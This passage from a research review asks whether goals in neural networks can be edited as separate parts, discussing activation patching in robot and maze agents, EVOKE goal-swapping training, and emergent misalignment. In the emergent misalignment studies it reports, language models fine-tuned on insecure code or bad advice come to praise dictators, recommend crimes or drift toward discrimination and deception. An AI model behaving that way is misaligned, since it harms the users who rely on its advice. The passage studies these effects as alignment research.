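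The results varied a lot with the scene and the number of features replaced. With a second type of autoencoder, random edits redirected the robot in up to 17 of 20 runs, probably because they were far larger than the natural difference between two words. Redirection alone is therefore weak evidence that the edited features represent the goal. Removing single features did very little in 39 of 40 trials. Even without an autoencoder, adding twice the average difference between the two words' activity redirected the robot in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs.

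As in OpenVLA, the edits had to come early. Patching only the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the tasks differed in where the object was, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to move. When the researchers also replaced the activity for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, patching worked up to layer 13. The goal evidently spreads from its word into the network's representation of the scene, so a late edit to the word alone misses most of it.

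Editing a model's representations may sometimes prevent behavior that a written prohibition can't. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a simulated agent tends to move towards places whose representations resemble that of its goal. The researchers set the representation of every place in one room to the negative of the goal's representation, and the agent found other routes to the goal. They call these experiments preliminary.

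### Swapping goals in a fixed situation

*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a model with sparse shifts in its goal. Its agents are language models that carry out household tasks in text, shop on simulated websites and answer questions by searching. In ordinary training, each situation comes with one goal, so a model can learn a habitual action for each situation and ignore the goal. EVOKE keeps the situation fixed and changes the goal. At a checkout page, for example, the agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection.

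The reasoning behind it separates what an action does from what it is worth:

J_g(s, h, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) u_g(h, s, a, s′)

J_g is the value of action a under goal g, given the current state s and the history h. T is the probability that the action leads to the new state s′, and u_g is how useful that result is for the goal. Swapping the goal is a sparse mechanism shift because it changes u_g but not T.

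For each goal, the model learns to rank the actions that advance it above the others, especially above wrong actions that the model itself favours. Guo and colleagues compared several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on household games it had not seen:

| Training | Success on unseen games |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60.4% |
| Ranking, original goals only | 82.8% |
| The same, with as many updates as EVOKE | 85.9% |
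| Imitation, with swapped goals | 84.3% |
| Ranking, with swapped goals (EVOKE) | 91.8% |

In a stricter comparison with equal numbers of situations, training examples and updates, swapping the goal in half the examples raised success from 78.8% to 84.5%. Swapping goals helps, but the choice of wrong actions matters at least as much. When the researchers ranked the right actions above random ones instead of above the wrong actions the model scored highest, success fell to 74.6%.

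They also built 812 test cases in which two goals call for different actions in the same situation. The model trained only on demonstrations chose the correct action under both goals in 19.5% of cases, and EVOKE did so in about 47%.

Guo and colleagues used linear probes on the model's internal representations to predict the effects of an action, such as whether an object would end up hot or clean. The probes were at least 97% accurate even before the model had trained on the games, so the model already had knowledge of T. They did not examine representations of the goal, look for u_g or try to edit it. EVOKE shows that varying the goal independently makes behaviour depend more on the goal, but it does not show whether the goal gets its own part of the network.

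### Narrow training with broad effects

The main evidence against neatly separate goals comes from *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

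One explanation is that the model treats bad code as evidence about who is writing. A change in that one variable would alter many things about the text at once, as when a physicist takes over a newspaper column. If so, a sparse internal change produces a broad change in behaviour. This would be consistent with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, but an engineer would struggle to alter one behaviour alone.

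Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model partly support this account. He had the model read identical responses, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted the directions in which its activity differed. The subspaces formed by these directions overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking such a subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace's contribution to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

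However, blocking the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Three attempts to remove the misalignment afterwards by editing the weights all failed. The evidence from the security course was also weaker in Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code, where the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answer to a question tended to be more harmful when the original model's activity on that question was closer to its activity on the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that were only prompted to act out a persona showed no such pattern, and the researchers reject the idea that the fine-tuned model takes on an evil persona.

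They also found no single direction for misalignment. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. Nadaf found a strongly shared direction among models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, but those datasets are similar in format. A direction found in one model may therefore not work in a model trained on different data.

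*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that learned to give bad medical advice but still answer other questions normally, because training penalised changes to their behaviour in other areas. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that the broad solution, general misalignment, is more stable and more efficient, which would explain why ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong alternative that fitted the narrow data as well with less broad harm. Separating the narrow behaviour from the broad one seems to need some added pressure in training, as separating modules does in small networks.

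The correlations in a model's earlier training data may matter too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work that attributes the spread to superposition, since strengthening one feature can also strengthen those that overlap with it. It also cites work finding that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. If this is right, earlier training data in which bad code and bad intentions varied independently might reduce the spread.

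Researchers could also miss side effects by asking too few questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 fine-tuned models on eight kinds of behaviour. A model trained on insecure code and one trained on flawed mathematics both scored zero on the eight standard questions, but the first had shifted noticeably towards discrimination and the second towards deception.

### The missing comparison

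No published experiment appears to test directly whether goals that varied independently in training are easier to edit. Such a test would require applying the same edits to at least two models that differ only in how their goals varied in training.

The maze networks would be the easiest place to start. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, with the cheese confined to regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of most of these networks but reported edits only for the 5 × 5 one. Repeating the edits on all 15 would show whether the cheese and the corner become easier to control separately when the cheese is less often in or near the corner during training. But all 15 networks were trained with cheese as the only goal, so this would test the effect of varying the surroundings, not the goal.

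The two EVOKE models from the equal-budget comparison are a better match for the question. They started from the same network and trained on the same situations, but only one had swapped goals in its training data. A researcher could patch activity from a run with one goal into a run with another, then count how often the model switches to an action that suits the patched-in goal and how often it does something useless. The model trained on swapped goals probably also responds better to a goal stated in words, so a fair score would compare each edit with the effect of rewriting the goal in the same model's input. Even if edits worked clearly better in the model trained on swapped goals, the result would apply only to goals named in the input. Testing goals fixed in the weights would require training agents whose reward changes without any instruction, then trying to edit what they had learned.
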